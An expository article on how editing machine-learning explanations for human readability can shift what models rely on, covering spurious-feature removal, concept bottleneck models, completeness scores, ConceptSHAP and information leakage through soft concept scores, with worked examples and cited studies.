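# How editing explanations for human readability can change what a model relies on

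## How an edit to an explanation can reach the model

An explanation of a machine-learning model gives a person the reasons for its output, in a form such as a list of the features that counted most, a set of named properties like "bone spurs", or a paragraph of text. People sometimes edit these explanations. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven data scientists for *Interpretability, Then What?*, two of whom had to remove counterintuitive patterns from lending models because lenders owe applicants an explanation. One of the two wanted a model that was easier to explain when a rejected applicant telephoned. Edits like these aim to improve legibility, which is how easily a human reviewer can read and follow an explanation. Some edits leave the model unchanged, while others change its outputs or what it learns, and the usual checks do not always reveal which has happened.

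A classifier can use a celebrity's photograph and two tags, one for hair colour and one for earrings, to judge whether the person is wearing lipstick. Hair colour is an odd reason for a verdict on lipstick, so a reviewer might delete that tag and retrain the model to make its list of reasons read better. Khani and Liang (2020) tested this deletion in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, though they were studying robustness, not readability. Accuracy barely changed, from 83.9 to 83.5 percent. They then scored each photograph with the earrings tag set to whichever value was worse for the model. This lowered accuracy by 15.4 points for the original model and 16.8 for the retrained one, so the retrained model depended more on earrings. Deleting the hair colour tag also lowered accuracy among people who wore earrings but no lipstick, from 37.0 to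 33.3 percent.

The shift is small, but a toy example from the same paper explains its direction. A model is trained on one case, in which one genuine feature and two spurious ones all equal 1, every other input is 0 and the right answer is 2. The three weights must therefore add up to 2. Of the many combinations that fit, the model learns the one with the smallest sum of squares, as linear models of this kind tend to under the usual training method, so each weight is 2/3. If one spurious feature is deleted and the model is retrained, the two remaining weights must add up to 2, so each rises to 1. The remaining spurious feature becomes a stronger proxy, a feature that stands in for another because the two are correlated.

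### Report, step or target

An explanation may only report on a fixed model, in which case editing it doesn't change the model's decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and produces a rationale after the model has decided. Rewriting that rationale changes the reader's beliefs but not the decision. A report can also be part of the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) discusses networks that predict the label on one branch and a set of named concepts on another. Overwriting a concept in such a network doesn't change the label, because no path runs from the concepts to the label.

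An explanation may instead be part of how the model computes its prediction. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict the risk of death. The model adds up one curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, and doctors can look at every curve. One curve lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, since hospitals had usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, but it was dangerous in a tool for deciding whom to admit. Because the model adds up the same curves that doctors see, setting this one to zero changes the predictions directly. The other curves keep their shape because nobody retrains the model.

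Or the explanation may be a target for training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

In one version, the penalty measures how strongly the output responds to an unwanted concept, such as gender in a model that screens résumés, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to task performance. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the total, but the formula doesn't specify which other feature the model should use instead. The lipstick classifier is a similar case, with a hard restriction instead of a penalty. It was retrained to find the best weights that didn't use the hair-colour tag.

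The effect of removing asthma from an explanation depends on where the edit is made. Deleting the word "asthma" from a written summary doesn't change the pneumonia model. Setting the asthma curve to zero changes the predicted risks but nothing else in the model. Dropping the asthma column and refitting lets the model recover part of asthma's effect through the other 45 features.

The consequences differ as well. Accuracy may fall, as it did when Khani and Liang removed the earrings tag itself and accuracy on lipstick dropped from 83.5 to 82.5 percent. The changes within subgroups were much larger. Accuracy fell from 95.0 to 84.1 percent for people wearing both earrings and lipstick, and rose from 33.3 to 59.1 percent for people wearing only earrings. Reliance may also move to another feature, as it did from hair colour towards earrings, with or without a visible loss of accuracy. When the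 edit is to a report, the risk is that the model stays unchanged while its explanation stops matching it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. They call this possibly the worst case, because the judge takes the account for the model's actual reasoning.

A change is silent when the usual scores do not show it. Accuracy misses many changes because it is an average. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, a team editing the pneumonia model found that predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, and raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy on a sample of 5,000 fell by 0.0004. Of the 28 patients the edit affected, two went from a correct classification to a false alarm. The physicians were happy to accept this, but they knew about it only because the software also displayed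 results for the affected patients alone. Even when accuracy does not change at all, a model may have swapped one concept for another, because, as Fel and colleagues stress, many different settings of its weights can reach the same score while relying on different concepts.

Readers may also give high ratings to highlights that have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People working with it would make better decisions, since sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, and they might well rate it highly.

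### Legibility, faithfulness and reliance

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually produced the output. The after-the-fact text generator can write highly legible explanations, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful. An explanation can also be faithful but too long to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, for hospital readmission, with 4,456 terms. Each term is an exact part of the computation, but no doctor would read them all, so the researchers showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients.

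A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the output, whether or not anyone has explained the model. Fel and colleagues distinguish relying on information from merely holding it. For example, a résumé screener may represent an applicant's gender in its activations (the numbers a network computes at its internal layers) and still give the same score to two applicants who differ only in gender.

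Reliance can shift while both of the other properties hold up or even improve. In the toy example, the printout of the weights after the deletion is shorter than before and accurately describes the retrained model, but a reader can see the rise from 2/3 to 1 only by comparing the two versions. Faithfulness therefore doesn't protect against a proxy, because a faithful explanation includes the proxy but readers may not recognise it as one.

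Reliance is also easier to test than faithfulness. Researchers can change a feature and see whether the model's output changes. The difficulty is changing only that feature. For example, swapping the gender on a résumé should leave everything else on it the same. Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody has a correct account of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess it through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings of faithfulness because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness graded by degree, since every explanation simplifies and would therefore fail a strict yes-or-no test.

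### The concept bottleneck model

Much of the evidence on edited explanations comes from a design that turns the explanation into a step on purpose. Koh and colleagues named it the concept bottleneck model. It works in two stages:

1. A concept encoder takes the input, say a knee x-ray, and gives a score to each concept on a fixed list, such as "bone spurs" or "joint space narrowing". A soft score is a continuous value such as 0.73; a hard score is rounded to present or absent.
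2. A label predictor takes those scores, and nothing else, and computes the final answer, here the severity of arthritis.

With an encoder g and a predictor f, the output for an input x is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. Training requires human annotations of the concepts, which both datasets included.

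There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns to match the human annotations while the predictor learns separately from the true annotated values. In sequential training the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's own imperfect scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise label error + λ × concept error. With λ close to zero this becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept names, and with λ very large it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues measured these errors on held-out data:

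| Training | What the label predictor learns from | X-rays: error in severity grade (scale 0–3) | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished encoder | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Scores from an encoder still in training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No named concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck does not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. It does on the birds, but joint training recovers most of the loss because training on the species label can then change the concept scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that jointly trained concepts can drift from their intended meanings. Independent training keeps them closest to those meanings, but the predictor must then use noisy scores that it was not trained on. In *Do Concept Bottleneck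 Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), jointly trained models with a single concept score made far fewer errors than a predictor given the concept's true value. The score must therefore have carried information beyond the concept it was named for, an effect that researchers call leakage.

The main attraction of the design is intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value by hand and the label predictor recomputes the answer. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that one score. When Koh and colleagues simulated this with the annotated values, correcting two concepts for each x-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An intervention also directly tests reliance, since it changes one score and holds the others fixed.

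Editing a concept score shows how the model's prediction responds, but not how the knee would. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the swelling score can still improve the prediction, but this doesn't show what treating the swelling would achieve. The test also loses its meaning if the label predictor has a side channel, which gives it information outside the named concepts. Someone may then switch "bone spurs" off in the list while the predictor still receives evidence of them from the image.

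Even without a side channel, good accuracy on labels and concepts does not show how a model will respond to a correction. One jointly trained x-ray model, with λ set low at 0.01, did slightly worse when it received the true concept values in place of its own, because its label predictor had adapted to concept scores that no longer matched their names well. The independently trained model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concept values were corrected. Koh and colleagues also replaced a three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer. Accuracy on labels and concepts stayed about the same, but interventions helped less, and they could not explain why. Researchers therefore often report three measures for such models. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists them as task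 fidelity (whether the labels are right), concept fidelity (whether the concept scores are right) and intervenability (whether the labels improve as people supply more true concepts).

### Counting information in bits

The standard unit of information is the bit. We can use it to check whether a list of concepts is enough to predict a label, and whether a score carries more information than its name. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

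Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A)

Here H(B|A) is the average uncertainty about B that remains once A is known. Suppose B is the result of a fair coin flip and A is a friend's report of it. The report supplies 1 bit of information about B if the friend is always truthful, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits if the friend is right nine times in ten, and none if the friend answers at random.

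Suppose we flip two fair coins. Let the input X be both coins, the label Y be the number of heads, and the only named concept C be "the first coin is heads". The label is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Once C is known, two equally likely values remain, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(Y;C) is 0.5 bits. Seeing both coins would remove the remaining bit, so the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C) is 1 bit. This is the information about the label that the input contains and the named concept lacks. A label predictor that received only the true value of C could expect to be right at most half the time. If it did better, it would have to be receiving information about the second coin, either through a side channel or through the score labeled "the first coin is heads".

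## Measuring whether readable concepts are enough to predict the output

Anyone who edits a list of concepts needs to know whether the remaining ones still account for the model's predictions. Completeness is how much of a model's accuracy a set of concepts can recover on its own. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) defined a score for it in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. The score can be computed for any trained network, including one with no concept bottleneck, without altering the network.

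### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues split a trained network at an intermediate layer. The first part turns an input into activations, and the second part, h, turns those activations into a prediction. A concept is a direction in the space of activations. In an image network, each patch of the image has its own activations, 512 in one of the paper's examples. The patch's score on a concept is the inner product of its activations with the concept's direction, which is large when the two point the same way. With five concepts, five scores replace the patch's 512 activations.

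To see whether the five numbers are enough, Yeh and colleagues train a map, g, that turns concept scores back into activations, which then pass through h as usual. The map is a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. Training adjusts g so that the final predictions match the correct labels as often as possible, while h stays fixed. Training a new classifier on the concept scores would also have been possible, but keeping h ties the result to the model under study and costs less computation. The score is

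completeness = (best accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

where "best" means the best over all possible maps g. In practice it is the accuracy, on held-out data, of whichever g the training finds. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they recover all of the model's accuracy.

Suppose a model sorts images into ten classes with 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 percent. If the concepts alone give 70 percent, completeness is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. A reviewer then deletes one concept because its example images seem unrelated. After g is retrained on the remaining concepts, they give only 50 percent accuracy, and completeness falls to 0.50. The model's own accuracy is still 90 percent, but the concepts now account for less of what it does. In a concept bottleneck model, the same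 deletion could lower the model's own accuracy, because the label predictor receives only the concepts.

Deleting a single concept can also make the output unpredictable. Yeh and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with m yes-or-no inputs, each as random as a coin flip, that outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are "yes" (a chain of the logical operation XOR). The full set of m concepts has a completeness of 1. If any one is missing, the output is a fifty-fifty guess, so completeness falls to 0. If m is 20, a list of 19 accurate, readable concepts doesn't help predict the output.

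### Sharing the score among concepts

Yeh and colleagues also divide the total among the concepts, with a method they call ConceptSHAP. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. Add the concepts to the list one at a time, note how much each raises completeness when it arrives, and average over every possible order:

share of concept i = Σ over sets S of other concepts: [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [completeness(S and i) − completeness(S)]

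The factorial term is the fraction of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i. This formula is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total; two concepts that add the same amount to every set get equal shares; a concept that never adds anything gets zero; and if the score is a weighted sum of two scores, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its shares under those two scores.

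Deleting a concept with a small share of the completeness score can still lower the score a lot. In the XOR example, a concept raises completeness only when it is added last, so each of 20 concepts gets a share of 0.05, but deleting any one of them reduces the score to zero. If two identical concepts each suffice to predict the output, each has a share of 0.5, but deleting one leaves the score unchanged. To find how much a deletion lowers completeness, a reviewer has to compute it again without that concept.

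### Trading completeness for coherence

Complete concepts need not be readable, so Yeh and colleagues search for directions that are both. They maximise

log-probability of the correct label given the concept scores + λ₁ × closeness of each concept to its nearest patches − λ₂ × similarity between concepts

The first term favours completeness. The other two form a regulariser, an extra term that steers training towards solutions with some desired property. People make sense of a concept by looking at the patches closest to it, so λ₁ favours concepts with a tight group of patches around them, and λ₂ pushes different concepts apart. The paper recommends choosing large values of λ₁ and λ₂ that still leave completeness high, usually above 0.95. The user gives up a little completeness for coherence, and the two λs control how much. The loss was small in the paper's own experiments. On animal photographs,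 completeness stayed above 0.9 for values from 2 to 20.

Closeness between lists of numbers is only a stand-in for human understanding, so Yeh and colleagues tested the concepts on people. They made artificial images from 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the labels. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten nearest examples of each discovered concept and named the shape those examples shared. Eight students judged the five concepts from each method.

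| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers agreeing with the majority (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness with coherence | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Principal components | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE, clustering patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE, clustering image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

The study was small and the images were simple, but the last row shows that readable concepts can miss much of what determines the output. Students almost always agreed about what the concepts showed, yet the concepts covered barely half of the shapes that mattered. Yeh and colleagues attribute such failures partly to several concepts showing the same shape.

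Yeh and colleagues searched for concepts in a network that classified photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 90 percent accuracy. They began with 70 concepts and dropped one of any two that pointed in nearly the same direction, leaving 53. Removing near-duplicates is fairly safe, because a close copy of each deleted concept remains. One of the 53 was grass, which ranked among the most important concepts for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A reviewer might well delete it as mere background, although it helps to account for the network's accuracy.

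The method also worked on film reviews, which a small network sorted into positive and negative with 90 percent accuracy. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, so with chance at 50 percent, the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89 percent. Two negative concepts had shares of 0.280 and 0.306, and two positive ones 0.174 and 0.141. These sum to 0.90 instead of 0.97, perhaps because Yeh and colleagues estimated the shares by regression.

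Yeh and colleagues then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Phrases from the first negative concept lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, where low means negative. Those from the second lowered it only to 0.364, although that concept had the larger share of completeness. A concept's share of completeness is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the output responds to it. They suspect that the second concept detects mildly negative reviews that the first misses.

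### Completeness in bits

Espinosa Zarlenga defines a set of concepts C as complete for a label Y if I(Y;X|C), the information about Y that the input X contains but C lacks, is close to zero. In the XOR example, this is 0 bits for the full set of concepts and 1 bit, all the information about the label, for any smaller set.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real sets of concepts are usually not enough to predict the output, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. How much worse a deletion makes this depends on the concept. "Black" implies "dark colour", so deleting "dark colour" loses information only about things that aren't black. But "scales" is indispensable for recognising reptiles.

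A concept can provide information about the label without improving accuracy over the best fixed guess. In the earlier example with two coins, where the label is the number of heads, knowing the first coin provides 0.5 of the label's 1.5 bits. But someone who knows the first coin can predict the label only half the time, the same as someone who always guesses "one head". Completeness is therefore 0.25 if "chance" means picking one of the three labels at random, and 0 if it means the best fixed guess.

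The same ambiguity affects a formula from Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*. They worked out the best accuracy that any g can reach when there is one yes-or-no concept c and the model's output is also yes or no, both coded as +1 and −1:

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × ( |mean output when c = +1| × P(c = +1) + |mean output when c = −1| × P(c = −1) )

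The concept splits the inputs into two groups, and g does best by giving each group the model's more common answer. If the model outputs +1 for a fraction p of a group and −1 for the rest, its mean output is 2p − 1, and the more common answer is right for ½ + ½|2p − 1| of the group. Averaging over the two groups gives the formula, so there is no need to train g.

Suppose that a fifth of all images show stripes, and that a model answers "zebra" for 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. If "zebra" is coded as 1 and "no zebra" as −1, the mean outputs are 0.8 with stripes and −0.9 without. The best accuracy from knowing only whether an image shows stripes is ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.94, which gives "stripes" a completeness of 0.88 when chance is set at ½. But the model answers "zebra" for only 22 percent of images, so always guessing "no zebra" is right 78 percent of the time.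 A coin flip used as a concept would therefore score 0.56, because the best predictor would ignore it and always guess "no zebra". Measured against that fixed guess instead of ½, the coin flip scores 0 and "stripes" scores 0.73. Reports of completeness for a rare class should therefore state the baseline.

### Labels, outputs and proxies

In the original score, g is trained to predict the correct labels instead of the model's own answers. If a model and its reconstruction from concepts are each right 90 percent of the time, completeness is 1. But if they make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on one input in five. The score can exceed 1 if g corrects some of the model's errors.

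Two models can also be equally accurate while relying on different concepts. Feng and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, on the same set of everyday images. Both were 87 percent accurate. By the paper's measure of concept influence, tails, torsos and legs had more influence on the forest's "cat" predictions, while eyes had more influence on the regression's. The forest also associated leather with chairs more strongly than the regression did, and this stronger association did not fit the data. Comparing the models' accuracy on the labels may not reveal these differences.

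Feng and colleagues therefore replace the correct label with the model's output. They point out that if the question is how an applicant's profession affected a loan decision, it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repaid. Completeness then measures agreement with the model, which is closer to what a reviewer wants.

A completeness score can't distinguish a feature the model relies on from a proxy for it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a model that looks only at an animal's colour, in a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs where 90 percent of the cats are white and 90 percent of the dogs are black. They use the example to criticise an older measure of concept importance, but it applies to completeness too. Knowing whether the animal is a cat is enough to predict the model's output 90 percent of the time,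 so the concept "cat" has a completeness of 0.8 even though the model doesn't rely on it at all. A reviewer who replaced "white fur" with the more presentable "cat" would lose a fifth of the completeness and name a concept the model doesn't use. If every cat were white and every dog black, the replacement wouldn't lower the score at all. Changing the animal while keeping its colour would reveal the error, because the output would stay the same.

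Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge in their review that even random directions carry some predictive information. If researchers remove accidental correlations from their concepts, the concepts can never be fully complete, because those correlations remain in the input and help predict the label. Choosing concepts for maximum completeness therefore discourages researchers from removing these correlations.

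### What a powerful map can find

To understand a prediction, a reader has to infer the output from the concept scores, and g stands in for that step. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that g should therefore be as simple as possible. The two-layer g in their experiments had about a million learned weights, too many for anyone to follow the calculation in their head.

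A map that flexible can also use details of the scores that the names don't describe. With the two coins, suppose the soft score for "the first coin is heads" is 0.9 when both coins are heads, 0.8 when only the first is, 0.2 when only the second is, and 0.1 when neither is. g can work out both coins from the exact score, so it can reach a completeness of 1 from a list that names only one coin. Rounding the score to present or absent would leave only the information about the first coin.

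*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind on a set of images with 40 named parts and 158 classes. A predictor given the true value of every concept reached about 12 percent accuracy, while concept bottleneck models with soft scores reached 71 to 75 percent and an ordinary network reached 77 percent. These models use a trained label predictor in place of g and h, so the completeness formula gives only a rough comparison. With chance at 1 in 158, the same 40 names have a completeness of about 0.15 with true concept values and 0.92 to 0.97 with soft scores.

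A high score from a powerful g therefore means only that the information needed to predict the output is somewhere in the concept scores. A low score is better evidence that concepts are missing, provided that training found a good g, which it doesn't always do. Kumar and Ahuja used the weights of an image classifier's last layer as the concepts, so the scores determined the output exactly and a simple map could have recovered every answer. But the trained g matched the network's top answer in only 9.0 percent of cases, and it did far better when random directions were used as the concepts instead.

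### Later uses and replacements

Some researchers treat a low completeness score as a sign that they should look for more concepts. *GCExplainer* (2021) explains networks that process graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. It reports a completeness of 0.713 on a dataset of molecules, where the network's accuracy was 0.869, and concludes that the search had missed some concepts.

Others have questioned how readable the concepts found by the search are. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used an intruder test, which involves spotting the example that doesn't belong to a concept. Accuracy ranged from 43 to 85 percent for concepts from Yeh and colleagues' method, and from 70 to 90 percent for a newer method designed for comprehensibility. On one set of Twitter posts, many of the older method's concepts had recognisable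 meanings but seemed redundant. The coherence regulariser produced readable concepts with coloured shapes, but it evidently doesn't guarantee them on real text.

Kumar and Ahuja replace g with plain arithmetic. They multiply each concept score by its stated importance in the explanation, add up the results for each class, and compare the outcome with the network's output for all classes. Unlike the original score, this also tests the stated importances. When they kept the correct concepts but made the importances random, the arithmetic still gave the network's top answer 97.5 percent of the time, but 86 percent of the probability would have had to move to other classes to match the network's full set of probabilities. The method applies only to a network's last layer, where the network's own calculation is equally simple.

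Researchers can also measure readability and faithfulness separately instead of combining them in one objective. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) estimate a concept's readability from how similar in meaning its most strongly activating words are. They measure faithfulness by removing the concept's direction from the activations and seeing how much the output changes. Alshami and colleagues delete concepts from a bottleneck one at a time, starting with the most useful, and plot the fall in accuracy. They call the result "output completeness", but it mainly measures whether a model's evidence is concentrated in a few concepts. On bird photographs, accuracy fell fastest in models with hard concept scores.

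Both tests leave the rest of the model unchanged. This matters for edits because a g retrained after each deletion can make up for the missing concept with correlated ones, which hides how much the original model depended on it. However, Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and that it can produce activations unlike any that real inputs produce, in which case the model's output may mean little.

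## How concept scores carry information their names do not express

A concept's soft score can contain more information about the label than the concept's true value does. This leakage complicates every edit to a list of concepts, because the names a reviewer works with may not express all the information the label predictor gets from the scores.

### Reading a label from an irrelevant concept

Suppose a model sorts images into two equally common classes, 0 and 1, and its only concept is "striped". Half of each class is striped, so the true value of the concept says nothing about the label. The encoder produces four different scores, each for a quarter of the images:

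| Image | Label | Soft score for "striped" | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 1 | 0.9 | present |
| Striped | 0 | 0.6 | present |
| Unstriped | 1 | 0.4 | absent |
| Unstriped | 0 | 0.1 | absent |

The rounded scores are correct for every image, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. But the unrounded scores also reveal the label. A small decision tree can split the scores at 0.5, then split the high ones at 0.75 and the low ones at 0.25. Within both the high and low groups, scores above the second threshold always mean class 1, so the tree makes no mistakes. A predictor that receives only the rounded scores is right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

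The explanation for one of these images might be "striped: 0.9, so class 1". It is easy to read, and the prediction does come from that number, but stripes have nothing to do with the class. Suppose a reviewer looks at a striped image with a score of 0.6 and confirms the stripes by setting the score to 1. The prediction changes from class 0 to class 1, although the original score already indicated stripes.

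Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how this could happen in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so training may store evidence of spread in the grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade would then overwrite that evidence without knowing it was there.

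### Why training produces leakage

Joint training minimises label error + λ × concept error, which favours leakage in the striped example when λ is below about 2.25. A common measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, averaged over the images. An encoder that scored every striped image 1 and every other image 0 would have no concept error, but the label predictor could only give each label a probability of one half, for a label error of 0.693. The leaky encoder has a concept error of 0.308 but allows a label error of zero, so its total is 0.308λ, compared with 0.693 for the other encoder.

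Raising λ doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to leak. If the encoder uses 0.99 and 0.98 for striped images, and 0.02 and 0.01 for the rest, the concept error falls to 0.015, and leakage still lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 46. The label predictor must then learn to tell much closer values apart, which is harder. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, a larger λ reduced leakage but never to zero. When λ was above about 10, some models learned the label poorly, and in others leakage rose again.

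Researchers first noticed the problem in jointly trained models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested x-ray models that each used a single concept to predict severity grade. The jointly trained models had an error of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for predictors given the concept's true value. The paper concluded that concept scores stay close to the true values in sequentially and independently trained models, because their encoders are not trained to predict the label. But for nine of the ten concepts, its sequential models predicted severity slightly better than the predictors given the true value.

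Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They took a set of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder with only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every remaining digit. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true concept values would have allowed 50 percent accuracy, but the soft scores gave 69 percent.

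A soft concept score carries extra information because it depends on how far an input lies from the boundary the encoder has learned between "yes" and "no". A digit that looks a little like a 4 scores higher than one that looks nothing like it, and that resemblance happens to help separate odd from even. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction in which the images vary, and that position was enough to predict odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues made meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the data, and even these leaked information in the same way, with more leakage when there were more concepts.

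Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed the effect with points on a plane, grouped in four clusters at different heights. From bottom to top, the clusters belong to classes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The concept is false for the lower two and true for the upper two, so knowing whether it is true does not help predict the class. An encoder that learns only the concept draws a line across the middle and scores each point by its distance from the line. As in the striped example, the scores are low for class 0, less low for class 1, fairly high for class 0 and highest for class 1. A simple classifier predicted the class with 85.6 percent accuracy from soft scores and 49.5 percent from hard scores. On a second dataset, where the concept was false for every point, the accuracies were 98.1 and 47.4 percent.

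Soft scores can also legitimately show when the encoder is unsure. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, one class consisted of points whose concept value was impossible to determine, so uncertainty identified the class. Single hard scores gave only 51.9 percent accuracy. The researchers then ran the encoder many times with random parts switched off, rounded each answer, and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to 95.2 percent on this dataset but stayed at chance on the four clusters. Averaging the unrounded answers instead brought the leakage back.

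### Missing concepts and simple predictors

People shorten the list of concepts and simplify the label predictor for legibility, but both edits can increase leakage. Parisini and colleagues used jointly trained models to test both edits on synthetic data and to test shortened lists on photographs of birds and skin lesions as well.

Shorter concept lists showed more leakage than full lists in 14 of 15 comparisons. Cutting the bird concepts from 112 to 22 lowered the highest accuracy possible from the true concept values from 100 to 83.6 percent. However, when λ was low, models with shortened lists predicted labels about as well as models with full lists, because their concept scores made up for the missing concepts. A reviewer who deletes concepts and retrains such a model could therefore conclude from its accuracy that the concepts were unnecessary.

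Mahinpei and colleagues found that concept scores can carry information about a property that none of the concepts name. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no properties, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them held. A jointly trained model with only two of the properties as concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, while the true values of the same two properties gave 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Each of the two concept scores also predicted the third property with an AUC of about 0.75, although the true values of the two named properties carry no information about it.

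A label predictor with a single linear layer is easy to read because it has one weight for each concept and class. But if the label depends on combinations of concepts, adding up weighted values is not enough. On three synthetic tasks of this kind, a linear predictor given the true concept values reached 69, 81 and 86 percent accuracy. In joint training, the encoder can do some of the missing calculation and pass the result through the scores. In seven of nine comparisons, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage on these tasks than on tasks that suited a linear predictor, and a high λ generally didn't prevent it. This might explain why interventions helped less when Koh and colleagues switched their x-ray model to a linear predictor.

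### Probabilities, logits, embeddings and side channels

How much information can leak depends partly on what the label predictor receives for each concept. A hard score, which is rounded to 0 or 1, can carry at most one bit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an improvised information bottleneck, meaning a representation that keeps what is relevant and discards the rest. An ideal concept score would retain everything about the concept (sufficiency) and contain nothing else (minimality). Training an encoder to predict a concept rewards sufficiency but does not enforce minimality.

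Rounding isn't a complete safeguard either. An encoder's mistakes can carry information, for instance if most of the unstriped images it marks as striped belong to class 1. Many hard scores together can also reveal a lot. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the handwritten digits than one might expect.

A soft score is usually a probability, but some models pass on the logit instead, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A logit contains exactly the same information as its probability, since each can be computed from the other, but they differ in how easily a predictor can use that information. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal, while their logits are 4.6 and 6.9, so two scores can both indicate near certainty about a concept and still be clearly different inputs to the predictor. Parisini and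 colleagues found that the lowest leakage they could reach was higher with logits than with probabilities, and that raising λ reduced leakage less with logits.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) replace each score with a list of numbers. For every input and concept, the encoder computes a probability p and two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The label predictor receives the mixture

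p × present vector + (1 − p) × absent vector

The concept error applies only to p, so the vectors can vary from image to image in any way that helps predict the label, even among images that are all certainly striped. This keeps accuracy high when concepts are missing. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90 percent of the bird concepts leaves a CEM's accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own experiments, stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own.

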